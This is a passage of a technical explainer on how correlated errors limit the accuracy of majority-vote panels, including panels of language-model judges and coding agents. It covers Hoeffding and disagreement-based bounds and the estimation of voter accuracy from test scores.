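The panels in the first and last rows would be hard to tell apart in a small experiment, because with 21 voters they are right 79% and 74% of the time. Both fall short of Hoeffding's bound of 81.4%.

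The beta distribution in the third row is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, here with parameters p(1 − r)/r and q(1 − r)/r. Lim and Durrant (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, use a slightly wider family that also allows weak negative correlation and includes the hypergeometric distribution as a special case. They measured the average accuracy and error correlation of up to 250 classifiers on held-out data, then used these to predict the accuracy of the majority vote. Their predictions were far closer to the actual accuracy than the binomial model's. This supports the smooth distributions in the middle rows of the table for ensembles like theirs, but does not guarantee an ensemble's accuracy.

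### How dependent real panels are

Studies of dependent votes often report an effective number of votes. If the errors of any two voters have correlation r, the share of correct votes in a panel of n has variance

(pq/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out, this variance approaches pq × r instead of zero as the panel grows. An independent panel with the same variance would have

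n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

voters, which is the effective number. It never exceeds 1/r. In Aksu's example, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten.

The effective number describes the spread of the votes and can mislead as a forecast of accuracy. The 21 voters with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.45 have an effective number of 3.0. A majority of three independent voters with accuracy 0.7 would be right 78.4% of the time, but the majority of these 21 is right only 66.0% of the time.

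Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the dependence among nine language models from seven developers on four tasks of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two replies. For the first three tasks, 100 people had labelled each item, and the answer most of them gave counted as correct.

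Kohli estimated each model's pattern of mistakes and simulated a panel with the same patterns but independent votes. The simulation grouped items into three difficulty levels by how much the human labels varied.

| Task | Panel | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

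On MNLI, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighting the votes by accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI, and no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap on any task. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Kohli notes that later ones may be less alike.

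On MNLI, the three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, and ten levels explained 13.5%. Kohli concludes that the models share mistakes beyond what difficulty explains. But the levels reflect what people find hard, and a question can be easy for people and hard for language models. The distinction doesn't matter for the guarantee, since either cause produces questions on which most of the panel is wrong.

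Kohli's estimate for people shows the effect of difficulty alone. On MNLI, ten human labels per item, drawn at random from the 100, were equivalent to about 5.8 independent votes. Random draws are independent once the item is fixed, so the whole loss comes from differences between items.

The panel's 72.0% accuracy on MNLI doesn't contradict the Hoeffding bound, which guarantees only 42% for nine independent voters at the judges' average accuracy of 67.5%. The bound is again loose enough to hold despite the accuracy lost to dependence. The binomial-style prediction of 94% has no such slack and is 22 points too high.

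The Hoeffding figure also fails for the coding agents in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, where 30 agents tried to fix the same 55 software bugs. Half of the agents ran on Claude Sonnet and half on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent succeeded if its fix passed at least 60% of the tests. The average agent failed on 35.6% of the tasks, but the paper reports that at least half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, or 41.8%. If the agents had failed independently, the binomial sum would give 7.5% and the Hoeffding bound would allow at most 28.8%.

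With only 55 tasks, the 95% interval for the panel's error runs from 29.1% to 54.5%, which is still above the Hoeffding figure. The evidence that the vote did worse than the average agent is weaker, because the interval for the 6.2-point difference includes zero and the difference disappears among agents that use the same model. The panel's make-up may explain the difference, because when all 15 Haiku agents fail a task, half of the panel is already wrong. Every agent came from one vendor, so the result does not show how a more varied panel would do.

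Several other panels of language models show the same pattern.

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When several models failed on a question, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option.
- In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made forecasts about stocks. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so three votes were worth 1.03. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% under independence.
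- *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) concerns repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes. Giving each attempt a different strategy seemed a natural remedy, but the paper reports that it did not work.

Mixing developers has helped in some tests. Turkmen and colleagues asked 12 models whether proposed answers to medical questions were correct. The models' hidden scores had a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 when the models came from the same developer and 0.4 to 0.5 when they came from different developers. Choosing five models for the information they added, rather than for accuracy alone, lowered the error from 17.0% to 16.3%. The most accurate model alone erred about 17% of the time. Kohli found a much smaller difference in correlation between same-developer and different-developer pairs, and the three most correlated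 pairs all combined models from different developers.

The average hidden correlation on the medical questions was 0.55. For voters who err 30% of the time, this corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.35, close to Kohli's 0.39. On film reviews, where the models were right 91% to 96% of the time, the hidden correlation was 0.90. If each voter errs 6% of the time, the formula for the floor then gives a very large panel an error rate of 5.1%, so voting helps little.

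Turkmen and colleagues also checked the shape of the dependence. They fitted the model to the errors of each pair of models and used it to predict how many models would fail together. The predicted distribution closely matched the observed one.

In an earlier test, from 2024, Lefort and colleagues applied their three-label majority vote to three language models trained on Bloomberg headlines, taking the correct labels from the market's movement the next day. They scored the models by F-score, which combines precision and recall. The single models scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and their majority vote did no better than the best of them. Adding the versions without this training raised the score by 0.01. From these results, Lefort and colleagues inferred indirectly that the models were not independent.

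The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a lack of improvement, not a measured correlation. Each model was right about 52% of the time. A vote of three independent models with that accuracy, whose errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, would be right about 59% of the time if ties were broken at random. A gain of seven points would have been visible in 65,000 headlines. But next-day prices can't be fully predicted from a headline, so some of the shared errors may lie in the labels.

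### Bounds from measured disagreement

Voters that err together also tend to agree, and agreement is easy to measure. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) reviews and extends bounds that use agreement between voters instead of assuming independence.

Let L be the average error rate, which is the mean of W. Let D be the disagreement, the probability that two voters drawn at random from the panel give different answers to a random question. The same voter may be drawn twice. On a yes-or-no question where a share W is wrong, the two answers differ with probability 2W(1 − W). Averaging over questions gives D = 2L − 2 × (the mean of W²), and therefore

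mean of W² = L − D/2.

The majority errs only when W is above 1/2, and then W² is above 1/4. Markov's inequality gives

panel error ≤ 4(L − D/2) = 4L − 2D.

Using Cantelli's inequality instead gives the C-bound. With M for the mean of W² and L below 1/2, it is

panel error ≤ (M − L²)/(M − L + 1/4).

Neither bound assumes that voters are independent or equally accurate. D requires only the voters' answers, but L requires questions with known answers.

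For a competent panel and two possible answers, Theisen and colleagues show that the majority's error lies between L − D and 2L − D, where L is the voters' average error rate and D is the average rate at which two voters disagree. The majority is therefore sure to err less than the average voter when D is greater than L. In their experiments, voting reduced error more for ensembles of decision trees than for ensembles of neural networks that fit their training data perfectly.

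Kim and colleagues define the polarization of an ensemble, η, as the probability that W is above 1/2 divided by the mean of W². For yes-or-no questions and an odd panel, this means that

panel error = η(L − D/2).

By Markov's inequality, η is at most 4, and it is at most 2 if the ensemble is competent. Kim and colleagues conjecture that η is below 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. Their image-recognition experiments mostly support this, but it is unproven.

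The table applies these bounds to 21 independent voters with accuracy 0.7 and to 21 voters with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.45. L is 0.3 for both panels, but D is 0.40 for the first and 0.28 for the second.

| Bound on panel error | What it assumes | Independent | Mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independence | 0.186 | 0.186 (too low) |
| Bax | Nothing about dependence | 0.573 | 0.573 |
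| 4L − 2D | Nothing about dependence | 0.400 | 0.638 |
| C-bound | Nothing about dependence | 0.200 | 0.635 |
| 2L − D | Competence | 0.200 | 0.319 (too low) |
| 4/3 × (L − D/2) | η at most 4/3 | 0.133 | 0.213 (too low) |
| True error | | 0.026 | 0.340 |

The bounds that are valid for both panels are loose. For the mixed panel, the two that use disagreement are weaker than Bax's, which uses only the error rate. The tighter bounds fail for this panel because it is not competent and has an η of 2.1.

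For yes-or-no questions, the numerator of η is the majority's error, so anyone with enough labelled data to measure η can measure that error directly. The formula therefore helps only if a value of η measured on one ensemble also holds for another. Kim and colleagues found that η stays nearly constant on a given dataset, whatever the type of network or its training settings.

They use this to predict the error of a large ensemble from three classifiers. Two random draws from N classifiers pick the same one with probability 1/N, so D grows roughly in proportion to (N − 1)/N, and measuring it on three classifiers is enough to estimate it for larger ensembles. With more than two labels, the method also depends on how often two wrong classifiers choose different labels, which requires labelled data to measure. On several image datasets, the predictions came close to the measured error, while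 the older bounds exceeded even the average error of a single classifier. However, the predictions are estimates and can fall below the true error. Kim and colleagues describe their own bound for finite ensembles as too loose to serve as an estimate.

### Accuracy estimated from a test

Even when votes are independent, p usually has to be estimated from a test. Suppose a voter gets 70 of 100 randomly chosen test questions right, though its true accuracy p could be lower than 0.7. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed share of correct answers exceeds p by t or more is at most exp(−200t²). Setting this bound to 5% gives t = √(ln 20/200) ≈ 0.122, so p is at least 0.578 with 95% confidence.

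Putting 0.578 into the Hoeffding bound for 21 voters reduces the guaranteed accuracy from 0.81 to 0.22. The drop is steep because the exponent contains the square of the margin over 1/2, and that margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.078.

Most of the loss comes from using a loose bound twice. Bax recommends binomial inversion for estimated error rates. Here it gives p of about 0.616, the smallest value at which the probability of 70 or more right answers out of 100 is at least 5%. The last two columns of the table below give the guaranteed accuracy of 21 independent voters for each value of p.

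| How p is obtained | Value used for p | Hoeffding guarantee | Binomial sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken as exactly 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Hoeffding lower limit | 0.578 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Binomial inversion | 0.616 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Lengthening the test raises the guarantee slowly, because the margin t is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If the voter still scores 70%, the Hoeffding guarantee rises to 0.66 with 1,000 questions and to 0.77 with 10,000. Testing all 21 voters on the same 100 questions gives 2,100 answers, but the formula should still use 100. The voters may err on the same questions, so their answers can't be counted as 2,100 independent observations.

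Knowing p precisely would still not rule out the panel with accuracy 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half, since its average is exactly 0.7. Detecting that variation requires answers from at least two different voters on each question. The share of questions on which both are right is 0.55 for that panel and 0.49 for an independent one, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance with 100 questions.

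If labelled questions are available, the whole panel can be tested on them, and the same method, binomial inversion, gives a lower limit on its accuracy. This limit requires no assumption about how the votes depend on one another, but it does require later questions to resemble those in the test. If a panel of 21 gets 97 of 100 questions right, its accuracy is at least 0.924 with 95% confidence, compared with the lower limit of 0.86 derived from a single voter's score.
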